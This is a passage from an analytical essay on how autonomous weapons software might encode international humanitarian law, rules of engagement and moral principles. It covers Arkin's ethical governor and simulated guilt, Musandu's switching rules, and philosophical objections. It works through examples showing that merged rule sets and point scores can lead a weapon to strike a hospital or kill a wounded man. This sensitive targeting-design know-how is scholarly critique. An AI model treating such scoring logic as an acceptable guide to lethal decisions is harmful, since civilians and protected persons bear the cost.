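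For a weapon, an army might collect the decisions of respected commanders on hundreds of cases like the truck, and train a model to predict them. Such a model could pick up considerations that no drafter would think to include in a written rule. Its main weakness is that it could match the commanders' decisions and still be wrong. If half the commanders share Walzer's view of the conscript and half share McMahan's, the army must still choose whom to copy. A reviewer also can't read a learned model line by line, as she could the ban on attacking retreating soldiers. Mistakes are easier to excuse in triage than in targeting, because a medic who chooses the wrong patient is at least trying to save someone, and most of the patients would want him to choose.

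### A bare minimum

Scholz and Galliott, in *AI in Weapons*, propose "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, which would only avert attacks on protected symbols, protected sites and people signalling surrender. They contrast it with far more ambitious "maximally-just" designs. For example, a person could aim a missile in the usual way, and the missile would turn aside if its camera picked up a red cross on a roof. Since MinAI can only call off attacks, an error would waste a missile or leave the original danger in place, but not create a new target. Galliott, in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argues that fears of speculative AI have kept armed forces from making their present weapons comply better with the law.

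The complaint is fair, although the practical benefit depends on what the software checks. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for another building. American investigators said that the crew could see no recognised emblem at night, so software that searched for a red cross would probably have missed it too. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list. Software that checked the target's coordinates against that list would have had a better chance of identifying the hospital. Enemies can also paint red crosses on ammunition stores, and crews who rely on the software may look less carefully.

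MinAI adds very little as a representation of morality, because the law already protects everything on its list. It would not protect the men in the truck. Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) run into the same problem in *The Future of War* because of how they define "ethical". They argue that ethical autonomous weapons should fight wars instead of human soldiers, but they call a weapon ethical if it follows the laws of war and the rules of engagement. By that standard, a weapon that killed the six men with the brigade commander's approval would have acted ethically, even though no one had answered the moral objection to killing them.

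### Simulated guilt

The encodings described so far test an action before it happens, whereas the guilt score in Arkin's ethical adaptor changes afterwards. Arkin and Ulam (2009) describe a prototype in *An ethical adaptor* and think the method could extend to compassion and empathy, and to robots that care for the elderly.

In an invented example, a drone's guilt starts at 0 and rises by 10 for each civilian death that the planners did not expect. The drone may not use bombs once guilt exceeds 20, missiles once it exceeds 50, or any lethal force once it exceeds 100. Its first bomb is expected to kill no civilians but kills three, which raises guilt to 30 and rules out further bombs. It then fires a missile that is expected to kill one civilian but kills four. After these seven civilian deaths, guilt is at 60 and the drone may use only its gun.

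Two blogs that relayed the *New York Times*'s coverage of the work differ on what triggers guilt. Barker writes in *Robotic Guilt* that guilt depends on the gap between expected and actual destruction, as in the example. If that is right, a drone that expects to kill five civilians and does so adds nothing to its guilt. In Moral Machines' *guilty robots make it into nyt* (2009), guilt rises with civilian casualties and damage themselves. An engineer would have to choose between penalising bad forecasts and penalising harm.

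In either version, the score depends on someone counting the dead. A camera above a collapsed house shows only the roof, and rescuers may take days to reach the people underneath. Until then, the drone's score doesn't include any deaths there. The restriction also applies to only one drone, although every drone with the same software may share the fault that caused the deaths. A sensible army would ground all of them at once, and doing so doesn't require a simulated emotion.

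It is unclear whether any armed force has adopted these designs. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Defense Department meant to use his architecture.

### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that no set of rules could capture moral judgement. On their view, someone with good judgement sees which features of a situation matter and how much, and no list of principles settles this beforehand. A machine that follows a list would therefore sometimes go wrong, however long the list.

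Sparrow adds that understanding what an action means is part of acting ethically. A program might use rules to distinguish murder from lawful killing. But he thinks murder is a great evil because of its place among our other moral and emotional responses, which a program lacks even if it sorts killings correctly. He suspects that people who expect ethical behaviour from a well-programmed machine assume that having a mind consists only of behaving in certain ways.

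These arguments count against any plan to give a weapon a complete morality and let it decide. They have less force against partial encodings, since a rule against attacking school buses does not require a full theory of ethics. The claim about rules also applies less directly to a model trained on people's decisions, which does not start from a list of principles. Such a model may still fail on a case unlike any in its training, and people may not discover this weakness until it fails.

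Skerker and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake a soldier can make. He can get a fact wrong, as when he takes a camera for a gun. He can have the facts right but act on them badly, for instance by reacting too slowly or missing. Or he can know all the facts and still come to the wrong moral conclusion. They accept that machines may one day make far fewer mistakes of fact and execution than people do, but deny that this would make machines capable of moral judgement. An army can still use that accuracy if it leaves questions of fact to the weapon and moral questions to people.

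### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser raise another objection that would apply even to a machine that always picked the right target. They imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. His country then fights a just war against an army drawn from that group, and he enlists. He obeys every rule and attacks only lawful targets. Most of us still think there is something wrong with his killing, and would rather the army sent someone else. He lacks the right reasons, and they argue that a machine does too, because it does not act for reasons at all.

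Skerker and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a machine has no bad reasons either. If many soldiers kill out of hatred, replacing them with machines removes that motive. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects that the whole argument treats the weapon as a decision-maker. He argues that the people who determined what kinds of target it would attack made the decision to kill, so we should examine their reasons.

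Heller's reply is convincing for the tanks on the road, where an officer chose the place, the forty minutes and the type of target and could explain each choice. It is weaker if an officer releases a weapon over a province for a week, because he has reasons for sending it but may have none for the death of any particular person it finds. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser write that a fall in civilian casualties from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override the objection about right reasons.

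### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow builds his own case on a 1972 essay by Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that whatever we do to a person intentionally, even in war, must be aimed at him as a subject. An attacker can meet this condition by recognising what about the enemy makes him a legitimate target. Sparrow argues that if a robot selects the target, nobody relates to the person who dies in this way.

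Sparrow acknowledges that if the robot is only a tool, the relation may hold between the officer who launched it and the people it kills, as it presumably does when a missile officer fires at map coordinates. He therefore appeals to convention instead. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, yet we regard it as a grave insult to the dead, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on shared customs. Surveys have found strong public hostility to robots that are allowed to kill people. He concludes that sending one expresses contempt for the enemy, as if they were vermin. He concedes that because customs change, this case is weaker than opponents of the weapons would like.

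Skerker and colleagues want a foundation that would survive a change in public opinion. They find it in what they call the martial contract:

1. A person who enlists gives up his right not to be targeted, but only towards enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war. In return he may target them.
2. Only someone capable of bearing duties can hold such a permission, and that requires an appreciation of the value of human life. We acquire this partly by having projects of our own and knowing that we will die.
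3. A machine has neither projects nor a sense of its own death, so soldiers cannot give it this permission.
4. An officer cannot pass his own permission on to the machine, just as an accountant who may read a client's papers may not send them to another firm.

The officer therefore wrongs the people his weapon kills, even if every strike is lawful and accurate. He would wrong them in the same way if he sent children or trained dogs to kill them.

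Critics can answer with a dilemma. If the weapon is simple, it is a tool like a rifle, and the officer does the targeting. If it is sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war, it may be an agent to whom soldiers could give permission. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple weapons but reject the one about sophisticated weapons, since good performance may come from better sensors and faster reactions rather than from agency. Their argument therefore depends on the distinction between a tool and a machine that selects targets, which diplomats in Geneva have also been trying to draw. It also starts from volunteers, so it doesn't establish whether conscripts have made any such contract.

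Heller's main answer to arguments from respect is that they would also rule out methods armies already use. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, can be dropped on a sonar contact and will attack whatever submarine it finds in range. Artillery barrages fill an area with shells. By his account, most American drone killings have been "signature strikes" on men whose names nobody knew. If armies have used these methods for decades without serious ethical objection, he sees no reason to single out autonomous weapons. This is a good reply to complaints about anonymity, but a weaker one to the martial contract argument, because human gunners still choose where to aim a barrage. A reader may also accept the comparison and conclude that signature strikes were worse than we thought.

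A programmer cannot answer the respect argument by adding a check to the weapon, because the argument is against a machine making the selection at all. But a designer can exclude people from the target profile, as the ICRC wants a treaty to require. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, reports Pope Leo XIV's warning in May 2026 that handing decisions on the use of force to machines undermines the basis on which any war could be justified.

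### How soldiers behave

Supporters of these weapons reply that soldiers often fall well short of the moral agent in such arguments. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, relies heavily on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and Marines in Iraq. Besides the one in ten who admitted mistreating non-combatants, he cites these answers:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
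|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Of the troops surveyed, 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels, which supports Arkin's point about machines that feel no anger.

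The figures are grim, but they cover only part of obedience to the laws of war. "Mistreating" meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking a non-combatant or damaging property, so the survey gives no rate of unlawful killing to compare with a weapon's errors. Most of the other questions were about attitudes. Troops reported on themselves, and some may not have admitted what they had done. The survey also concentrated on units that had seen a lot of combat, so it does not represent the whole force. It covers only one counter-insurgency, in which the enemy wore no uniform, and Sparrow thinks robots would have the most trouble telling fighters from civilians in that kind of war.

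Sparrow also rejects the standard of doing better than human soldiers. He argues that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't defend himself by saying that other soldiers usually kill three, because we expect soldiers not to kill civilians negligently at all. He thinks that an army which deploys a machine knowing that it will sometimes kill civilians unlawfully can defend itself only by comparing the number of deaths. Many people would consider a large enough fall in civilian deaths a very good defence.

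The survey better supports another of Arkin's suggestions, that robots working alongside soldiers could monitor everyone's conduct and report violations. About half the troops would not commit to reporting a comrade even for killing an innocent person, so an independent record could be valuable, and a robot could keep one without being armed. Their answers are also a reason to be cautious about training a moral model on the judgements of ordinary troops.

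### Mercy

*Programmed to Obey* (2025), an article in a Columbia human rights law journal, argues that the laws of war permit killing the enemy but seldom require it, so the regulation of war relies on people's capacity to do more than the law demands. This argument against autonomous weapons would hold even if they followed the rules better than people do.

Walzer describes a case much like Orwell's, from Anzio in Italy during the Second World War. British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring weather and had not noticed that he was exposed to their fire. They argued about whether to shoot him, then scared him away. Their sergeant was annoyed, since the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were.

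Heller takes the sergeant's side. The German might have gone on to kill British soldiers or murder prisoners, and an army that regularly spared its enemies could lose a war of self-defence. Heller also thinks mercy is too rare to matter much, and cites figures from Vietnam, where about 90% of soldiers fired at the enemy in combat. And compassion does not protect civilians whom soldiers kill by mistake, who by one estimate made up 70% of the civilian dead in Afghanistan and Iraq.

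The evidence on how rare mercy is in war is disputed. Arkin quotes a 1947 study by S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that only 15% of the American soldiers he interviewed had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since cast serious doubt on these figures. Arkin presents them in a section on human failings, but for anyone who thinks needless killing is wrong, even of enemy soldiers, some of the men's reluctance to fire was to their credit. An autonomous weapon would hold back in this way only if someone programmed it to.

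A programmer could make the weapon spare one lawful target in ten at random. This might match how often people show restraint, but it would not be mercy, because the targets would be spared by chance rather than for a reason. The weapon would be as likely to spare a sniper as the German in the sun.

### Refusal

Soldiers sometimes refuse orders, and nobody can fully specify this behavior in advance either. Heller has a strong answer for illegal orders, which is that engineers could lock the legal bans so that no operator or commander can override them. The weapon would then not attack anyone it had classified as a civilian, whereas he thinks soldiers carry out illegal orders far more often than they disobey them.

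The lock works against a rogue lieutenant but is much less useful against a government, which can order its engineers to remove it. To carry out a massacre with soldiers, a regime has to find many people willing to shoot, and some of them may refuse. With autonomous weapons, it needs a few programmers and technicians to cooperate.

Legal bans don't help when an order is lawful but wrong, or when its legality is unclear. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. The officers were not following a rule written for that situation, but autonomous weapons would have needed one to hold back.

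Designers can leave room for mercy and refusal by keeping a person at the points where either is most likely to arise. The rules of engagement card in the valley already does this, perhaps by accident, because the brigade commander can refuse the request to strike the truck without giving a legal reason. He is more likely to consider refusing if the screen shows six men on a bench than if it shows "military vehicle, 0.96". Operators also need to be able to press "hold" without justifying themselves to the software or, up to a point, to their superiors.

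This takes time, sometimes loses a target, and needs a working link. Once a weapon is out of contact, its commander can spare only the kinds of targets he thought to exclude before launch. He might remember to exclude retreating trucks and field kitchens, but he would probably not have thought of a German who had stopped to enjoy the weather.

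## What goes wrong when the three are merged into one rule set

The brigade commander might refuse the request to strike the truck because he doubts that the strike is lawful, or because he does not want to kill six men half an hour before a ceasefire. A log entry of "strike blocked" would not show which reason applied. A merged rule set, meaning one list or score in which software treats legal, command and moral norms alike, creates this problem for every rule in the weapon. It often gives the right answer at the moment of firing, but it causes trouble later, when someone edits a rule or has to explain a strike.

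### Labels the governor does not use

Arkin's ethical governor merges its rules only partly. Its database records the origin of each constraint, so a reviewer could sort them by origin. But the governor ignores origin when it evaluates a strike, and blocks the strike if any active prohibition is true.

The designers describe the field that orders the rules once as the legal principle involved (discrimination, for example) and once as the rule's origin. Under the second description, the source would affect which rule the governor checks first but not the result, because a single prohibition is enough to forbid an action.

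The published algorithm shows how easily a rule's source can get lost. In the simulated missions, the prohibition on attacks outside the mission boundaries has "ROE" in its origin field. But the programmers, who had designed the labels themselves, wrote the comment "permission denied by LOW", meaning the laws of war, on the branch that handles any violated prohibition. According to that comment, a drone that held fire on a tank ten metres outside its area did so because the law required it. This is a small slip in a prototype. The comment does not affect what the program does, and the governor also reports which constraint stopped the strike, so an operator could look up the true origin.

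### Musandu's four conditions

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed a more thorough merger. Under his protocol, a weapon may attack only after verifying that the strike complies with the laws of war, the rules of engagement, and its owner's ethics and "worldview".

Whenever the weapon senses a target, it generates a "codified key", a record whose segments include the time, the target's assumed value, and whether the target is hostile or a combatant. The key then triggers one of 14 switching rules. For example, Rule 1 starts a pre-programmed attack, and Rule 8 makes the weapon track a surrendered target but not attack it. Rule 3 prevents any attack that the laws of war "and/or" the ROE do not permit.

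Musandu wants investigators to use the keys like an aircraft's black box, but none of the segments he lists records which norm applied. An investigator who learned that Rule 3 had blocked a strike could not tell whether the strike would have been a war crime or a departure from orders. The list of segments is open-ended, so an engineer could add one for the source of the norm, but the software could fill it in only if Rule 3 were first split into separate rules for law and orders.

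If a key triggers two rules, the protocol treats this as an anomaly, cancels any action that has not yet begun, and waits for the next key. Suppose the ROE authorise an attack on a convoy, but its crews have just surrendered. The weapon correctly holds fire, but because two rules conflict, not because the law outranks the order. If the sensors miss the crews' raised hands a second later, the next key may trigger only the rule authorising the attack.

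Musandu does not define the owner's ethics and worldview or give them a switching rule of their own. He holds that a weapon can be only as ethical as its owner. A militia that thinks the villagers on the other side deserve to die would easily satisfy the ethical condition, so the villagers would have to rely on the legal one. However, Musandu leaves military necessity and the overall proportionality of an operation to the people who deploy the weapon, so he merges less than his four conditions suggest.

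Official documents also put law and policy side by side. *Mors Ex Machina* quotes a forecast that AI systems will make combat decisions "within legal and policy constraints". It also quotes a 2011 British defence ministry note that makes compliance with both the principles of the law of armed conflict and the ROE a condition for letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. Both requirements are sensible, but a strike that violates only the ROE is a breach of orders, whereas violating the law of armed conflict may mean that people were killed unlawfully.

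### Matthias's criticism

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that the governor involves a "fundamental confusion" because it mixes up the properties of laws, just-war principles, ROE (which he calls "terms of engagement") and moral rules.

He also thinks the name "governor" is misleading. The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, but the people who design or operate an armed robot may want some of the strikes that its governor would block. Matthias argues that this clash of interests makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed. A steam governor corrects the engine whenever its speed departs from a set value. He denies that moral behaviour likewise consists in correcting departures from a "reference ethical action", a picture that leaves out conscience and dissent. He also fears that experimental "moral"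 controllers will regulate ethical questions on the battlefield ad hoc, without public scrutiny or democratic control.

"Impossible" seems too strong, because armies do restrain themselves against their short-term interests, using military police and courts martial. But the conflict of interests is a good reason to ask who can edit the rules. The charge of confusion is partly fair. Arkin's records list law and ROE separately, but the evaluation treats them alike, and he calls whatever passes it "ethical".

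In *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* (Reisener and Lehr, 2012), an interview in German, Matthias takes an example from Arkin's book, which cites ROE from the Kosovo conflict. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack. Another makes an enemy aircraft a legitimate target while it flies over enemy territory. Matthias reads the second rule as covering airliners and concludes that the ROE contradict themselves and cannot serve as binding instructions.

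A fighter pilot would probably not be confused, because he would take "enemy aircraft" to mean military aircraft. The governor's ban on attacking civilians would also prevail, provided the classifier recognised the airliner. The example is better evidence that ROE depend on law their drafters did not repeat, since software that had only the second rule would shoot the airliner down.

Matthias told Reisener and Lehr that a secret circle of military officials writes the ROE and answers to no one. This is overstated, because in the United States a civilian defense secretary approves the standing rules. Matthias's stronger objection is that morality is supposed to be impartial and so must sometimes favour the enemy, but an army has a strong incentive to program a version that favours its own side. ROE are supposed to serve one side, so they cannot replace moral principles.

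### A hospital and a 500-metre zone

Suppose there is a hospital in the valley, which IHL forbids attacking, and the brigade commander adds an order not to fire at anything within 500 metres of it. An engineer notices that one line of code can enforce both rules. The weapon blocks the strike whenever *d* < *r*, where *d* is the distance in metres from the target to the hospital and *r* is the radius of the no-fire zone. In the table, we assume that a strike on a tank would harm neither the hospital nor any civilians.

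| Target | IHL alone | Merged rule, *r* = 500 | Merged rule, *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital (*d* = 0) | Forbidden | Blocked | Allowed |
| A tank 450 metres away | Permitted | Blocked | Allowed |
| A tank 600 metres away | Permitted | Allowed | Allowed |

The line works until the enemy finds out about the zone and parks tanks in it. The brigade commander is allowed to cancel his own order, so he sets *r* to zero. No distance is less than zero, so the line now blocks nothing, and the software permits an attack on the hospital. The commander has deleted a legal protection he had no power to waive, probably without realising it. Changing the test to *d* ≤ *r* would hardly help, because with *r* at zero it would protect only the single point the software stores as the hospital's position. A strike on a wing 40 metres away would pass.

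The opposite mistake is less deadly but still matters. While *r* is 500, a positioning error leads the weapon to destroy a tank 450 metres from the hospital, leaving the hospital undamaged. The strike departs from an order but is lawful. The log nevertheless records a breach of the hospital rule, which sounds like a war crime.

In the same way, an exception to one rule can end up applying to another. If the engineer attaches Article 13's exception for harmful acts to the merged line, the exception removes the 500-metre zone along with the hospital's protection whenever it applies, even if the commander wanted the zone because refugees are camping around the building. The rule on cultural landmarks in Arkin's prototype shows that this mistake is plausible.

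People may also misread the software's warnings. An operator who sees the same "violation" warning for the zone and for the hospital will find that most warnings concern the zone and that his superiors can lift those. He may come to assume that they can lift any warning. A more cautious officer may make the opposite mistake and leave his own troops under fire from a tank at 450 metres because he thinks the law protects the tank.

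### When 130 points outweigh the law

A list at least blocks the strike if any one prohibition applies. A single score allows the software to trade one norm against another.

Suppose engineers give each strike a mission value, subtract 60 points for each line of the ROE card it breaks and 100 for a breach of IHL, and program the weapon to choose the option with the highest total. The weapon has one warhead left and has found two enemy officers. The enemy's artillery commander is lying beside the road, too badly wounded to move. His deputy is driving away from the front, 480 metres from the bridge, and nobody has asked the brigade commander to approve a strike on him. The staff give a strike on either man a mission value of 130 points.

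| Option | Mission value | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the wounded commander | 130 | 100 for breaking the law | 30 |
| Kill his deputy | 130 | 120 for breaking two lines of the card | 10 |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weapon kills the wounded man, and would have done so even if the deputy had been elsewhere, because 30 is more than 0. With the deputy there, it commits the equivalent of a war crime to avoid two breaches of brigade policy.

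Raising the legal penalty to 1,000 points would not solve the problem, because the weapon can only estimate the probability *p* that a man is wounded. The expected penalty is 1,000*p*, and the weapon fires whenever this is less than the mission value. It will therefore shoot the artillery commander if the chance that he is wounded is below 13%, but a private worth 20 points only if the chance is below 2%. The permitted risk of killing a man who is already out of the fight rises with his military importance, whereas Article 41 protects him regardless of his importance.

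An infinite penalty would not work either. Sensors can rarely rule out completely that a person is wounded, and even a tiny chance of it would stop the weapon from firing. People have to decide how much doubt is acceptable whether they use a score or a ban. The score is objectionable because it makes the acceptable amount of doubt depend on the target's value.

Schieman sees a vast moral difference between a rule that forbids targeting civilians and one that forbids it only other things being equal. He worries about systems that learn lawful conduct from data without representing the law explicitly. Combining written rules and mission value in a single score has the same effect, because each ban then holds only until the mission is valuable enough to outweigh it.

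Similarly, according to Briggs, Arkin's simulated guilt includes a scale factor that reduces the guilt a robot accrues on missions of high military necessity. If the guilt score is meant to detect a weapon that kills more civilians than its planners expected, the mission's importance is a poor reason to ignore the fault, even though the proportionality rule also allows more civilian harm for a greater military advantage.

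### What investigators need to know

In 2016 the US military published its findings about its attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz. Investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken both the ROE and the law of armed conflict, but that this was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties, and none faced criminal charges. The charity, which had called for an independent inquiry, disputed the outcome. It could challenge the reasoning because the military had addressed the orders, the law and criminal intent separately.

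The investigators could not have given any of those answers from an entry such as "constraint 212 violated". They would have had to find out why the constraint existed, perhaps years after the officer who requested it had moved on. They would also have needed to know its origin to decide whom to blame. If brigade had chosen the wrong distance, the brigade commander would have to explain it, but if an engineer had mistranslated Article 13, the ministry would have to correct every weapon that runs the software. A ministry that only counted violations would give a shot ten metres outside a boundary the same weight as the killing of a prisoner.

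### Borrowed rules

Armies that fight together may share software, and armies that buy weapons abroad often get the supplier's software too. A merged list will then put one country's policy into another country's weapons without labelling it as policy. If the hospital rule comes with *r* = 500 and the description "protection of medical units", the buyer's lawyers may think the distance is the supplier's interpretation of the law. They could make the same mistake with a casualty cut-off value.

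Even an accurate "law" label can mislead an ally. Britain has joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, but the United States has not. A rule forbidding them is therefore law for a British unit, but the treaty does not bind an American unit that borrows the software, though its commander could adopt the ban as policy. The result is worse if the British unit borrows an American list that lacks the ban, because its software then omits a treaty obligation.

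A weapon could also act on an ally's decision about who is hostile. Musandu wants weapons to exchange codified keys so that one can pass a target to another with more suitable munitions. The key describes the target as "hostile", but in American ROE a force may be "hostile" because a commander has declared it so. If an ally that has made no such declaration receives the key, its weapon might attack people whom its own government has not authorised it to attack.

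### Restraint mistaken for custom

In 1969 the International Court of Justice held that even habitual conduct does not create customary law unless states believe the law requires it, because states do many things regularly out of courtesy, convenience or tradition. Suppose an army's weapons hold fire within 500 metres of hospitals for ten years, and this restriction is labelled in the software as a requirement of the laws of war. A foreign court could cite the practice, and cite the label as evidence that the state believed the law required it.

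American officials have worried about this kind of inference for years. In 2006 the legal adviser of the State Department and the general counsel of the Pentagon criticised the ICRC's study of customary law, partly because it relied on military manuals, which may contain guidance that states adopted for policy reasons. A 2016 executive order on civilian casualties stated that the United States routinely applied standards more protective than the law "as a matter of policy", wording that lets the government show restraint without conceding a legal duty.

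A manual's wording can show where an army is interpreting the law rather than quoting it. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Schieman notes that a US Army manual of 1956 construed this article as prohibiting assassination and putting a price on an enemy's head. Readers could tell that this was the army's interpretation because the manual tied the ban to the article, context that a line in a merged rule set lacks.

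The risk that coding a voluntary precaution as law will make it binding seems small at present. One army's software cannot create customary law, which requires general practice among states. Other states can hardly rely on code they have never seen, although exports, joint operations or a lawsuit might reveal it. The effect on the army's own decisions may matter more. A legal adviser who fears that a precaution will become a duty could recommend against the 500-metre zone around the hospital, and people there would lose protection that the commander was willing to give them. An engineer can also do damage by filing a legal ban under ROE, because a record that lists the ban on shooting prisoners as mission policy suggests that the state considers it optional.

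### "Ethical" as another word for compliant

Arkin's book, as quoted by Briggs, defines a robot's lethal responses as ethical if they satisfy constraints derived from the laws of war and the ROE. By this definition, destroying a tank ten metres outside the mission boundary is unethical until brigade moves the boundary to include the tank. Once a robot's guilt value passes its maximum, no lethal response counts as ethical for that robot, so the same strike may be unethical for one drone and ethical for another whose guilt value is still below the maximum.

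Arkin's reasons for wanting compliance are good, but they are also not distinctively moral, because a general could accept all of them without caring about the people who die. In Hyman's article, Arkin says that when troops break the law, the military worries about war crimes charges, the effect on soldiers' morale and growing hostility among local people. He concludes that the military's robots must obey the law for the same reasons.

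Arkin could reply that he openly defines "ethical" as a technical term, and that the laws of war have plenty of moral content. That is a fair answer to anyone who reads the definition, but a minister who reads only that a weapon has an "ethical governor" may well assume that someone has considered the moral objections to its use. Schieman thinks it obvious that a person can follow the law and still act immorally, so soldiers ought to aspire to more than legal compliance. An operator has less reason to ask whether a strike is right if the software has already labelled it "ethical".

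### The case for one list

A single list is still simpler to verify if it is a fixed list of bans. The weapon must hold fire whenever any ban applies, so the answer is the same however an engineer groups the bans, and each extra layer of software can add bugs. This argument does not cover scores, where the result depends on the weights, or actions that no rule mentions, where the right default depends on whose rules they are. It also fails once someone edits the list. A team could prove that the weapon never fires when *d* < *r*, and the proof would still be valid after the commander had set *r* to zero and exposed the hospital.

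Soldiers manage with a single card that mixes different kinds of rules. The card that American ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003 prohibited attacks on anyone who had surrendered, and also stated that General Order 1A, which banned alcohol among other things, remained in effect. No one thinks the troops saw drinking and shooting prisoners as the same kind of offence. MacIntosh (2017) argues that deploying a robot is ethically much like deploying a soldier, because in both cases we authorise an agent to act for us and then do not directly control it. If so, a mixed list that works for soldiers might also work for robots.

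But MacIntosh makes an exception for the limits of robot technology at a given time, and the card falls within it. Soldiers are trained in the law of war before they see the card, so most would not shell a hospital even if brigade left out the line about hospitals. A weapon with a simple rule list would have no other rule against it. A controller built on a language model would have some background knowledge of the law, but an army that relied on that knowledge would lose the ease of verification that made the single list attractive.

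The third defence is that ROE already incorporate the law, so coding the two separately duplicates work. Many ROE do repeat legal bans, and some state that forces must always comply with the law of armed conflict. A soldier can follow that instruction by drawing on his training, but software can't follow it unless someone has also encoded the law. An engineer who encodes only the rules that drafters thought worth writing down can leave out other legal requirements, as the Kosovo rule on enemy aircraft shows.

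Schieman's account of legal reasoning suggests a better argument for merging. He points out that people rarely apply a rule by itself, and usually have to reconcile it with others and work out which takes precedence. A weapon must likewise reach one decision, to fire or to hold, which is a reason to combine the results of applying the law, the rules of engagement and the moral principles to a strike. But to work out which result takes precedence, the software needs a record of which source each one came from.

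## Keeping the three apart in one decision procedure

Software can reach a single decision without merging the three kinds of norm if it evaluates each kind separately and combines only the results. The layered design described below is a synthesis; no published source proposes all of it. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, keep a separate set of norms for each stakeholder in a machine's behaviour, and want the machine to choose an act that every stakeholder considers ethical, if one exists. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that learned software may reduce a machine's authority but never extend it. Research on self-driving cars offers ways to rank rules when a machine can't obey them all.

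### Acts that every layer allows

Let *A* be the set of acts open to the weapon at a given moment, such as striking a tank, holding fire, looking again from another angle or asking brigade. The legal layer returns *L*, the acts in *A* that IHL allows. The ROE layer returns *R*, the acts the card allows, and the moral layer returns *M*, the acts that the army's chosen moral principles allow. The weapon may choose only from

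*P* = *L* ∩ *R* ∩ *M*.

An act is in *P* only if all three layers allow it. Any one layer can therefore rule out a strike, however valuable the target. Mission value matters only when the weapon chooses among the acts in *P*.

In the case of the truck before the ceasefire, *L* includes the strike, *R* excludes it until the brigade commander approves, and *M* excludes it because the deaths would achieve almost nothing. The weapon holds fire, and its log records two separate objections. If the commander approves at 11:40, only the moral objection remains.

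The software should run all three layers even after one has ruled out an act, or the log will contain only the first reason for ruling it out. Separate layers also let an engineer set different defaults for the law and for a Sanremo-style rules-of-engagement card when no rule mentions an act.

Software can't work out *L* by itself. For proportionality, the legal layer checks only that a person has made the assessment and that it has not lapsed.

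*Law at the Speed of AI* describes a mechanism that could limit the weapon to acts that all three layers allow. Under what it calls a conjunction clause, each named officer's system contributes part of a digital credential only if its verdict is "allow", and the act goes ahead once enough parts have arrived. An engineer could assign the parts to layers instead of officers, but would have to require every part. If two out of three were enough, an act could go ahead with approval from the rules-of-engagement and moral layers even if the legal layer had rejected it.

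### Who may edit each layer

Every constraint needs a source label showing where the rule comes from, who may change it and what follows from a breach. The table lists suggested labels and editing rights for three rules about the hospital in the valley.

| | Legal layer | ROE layer | Moral layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Do not attack the hospital | Do not fire within 500 metres of it | Do not fire nearby while staff are moving patients |
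| Source | Additional Protocol I | Brigade order | Ministry policy, adopted by a named official |
| Who may edit it | The ministry's lawyers, with a second signatory, if the law or their reading of it changes | The issuing officer or a superior; subordinates may only tighten it | The official who adopted it |
| Who may lift a block during a mission | Nobody, though a person may correct a mistaken fact | The officer named in the label | Someone that official has named, who must record a reason |
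| What a breach may lead to | State responsibility; prosecution for a war crime | Military discipline | Blame, and a review of the policy |

The brigade commander's account should have no access to the legal layer, and the layers should share no adjustable settings. In the merged version, one number set the protection for both the hospital and the zone around it. With separate layers, the legal rule doesn't contain that number, so the commander can't weaken the rule by changing the number.

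When brigade issues a new version of the card, *R*′, the weapon's options come from *L* ∩ *R*′ ∩ *M*. This set is always part of *L*, whatever the new card contains, so the card can only narrow what the legal layer allows. This guarantees lawful options only if the legal layer encodes the law correctly, and no card will reveal an error such as an engineer's mistranslation of Article 13.

A stricter check that rejected any card permitting something outside *L* would reject nearly every card, because "you may engage military vehicles in Area North" literally covers a military truck full of prisoners. Flagging any line that names a protected class, such as ambulances, would be more useful. The software could also run the old and new versions of the card on a set of sample cases and show the officer every act that only the new version permits. If he removed the zone around the hospital, he would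 see tanks on that list but not the hospital.

Machine-learning components need a similar limit. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, such a component may deny an act, refer it to a person or require another approval, but it can't turn a denial into permission.

### A tank 300 metres from the hospital

Suppose an enemy tank is 300 metres from the hospital. This time a strike might injure civilians on the road outside, so the strike's effects matter as well as its target. The moral layer does not block the strike, and nobody at the hospital has done anything that would end its protection.

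| Radius of the no-fire zone | Legal layer on the tank | ROE layer on the tank | What decides | Strike on the hospital itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 metres | Allows a strike only after a proportionality assessment and precautions | Refuses, because 300 is less than 500 | The ROE layer | Forbidden by the legal layer |
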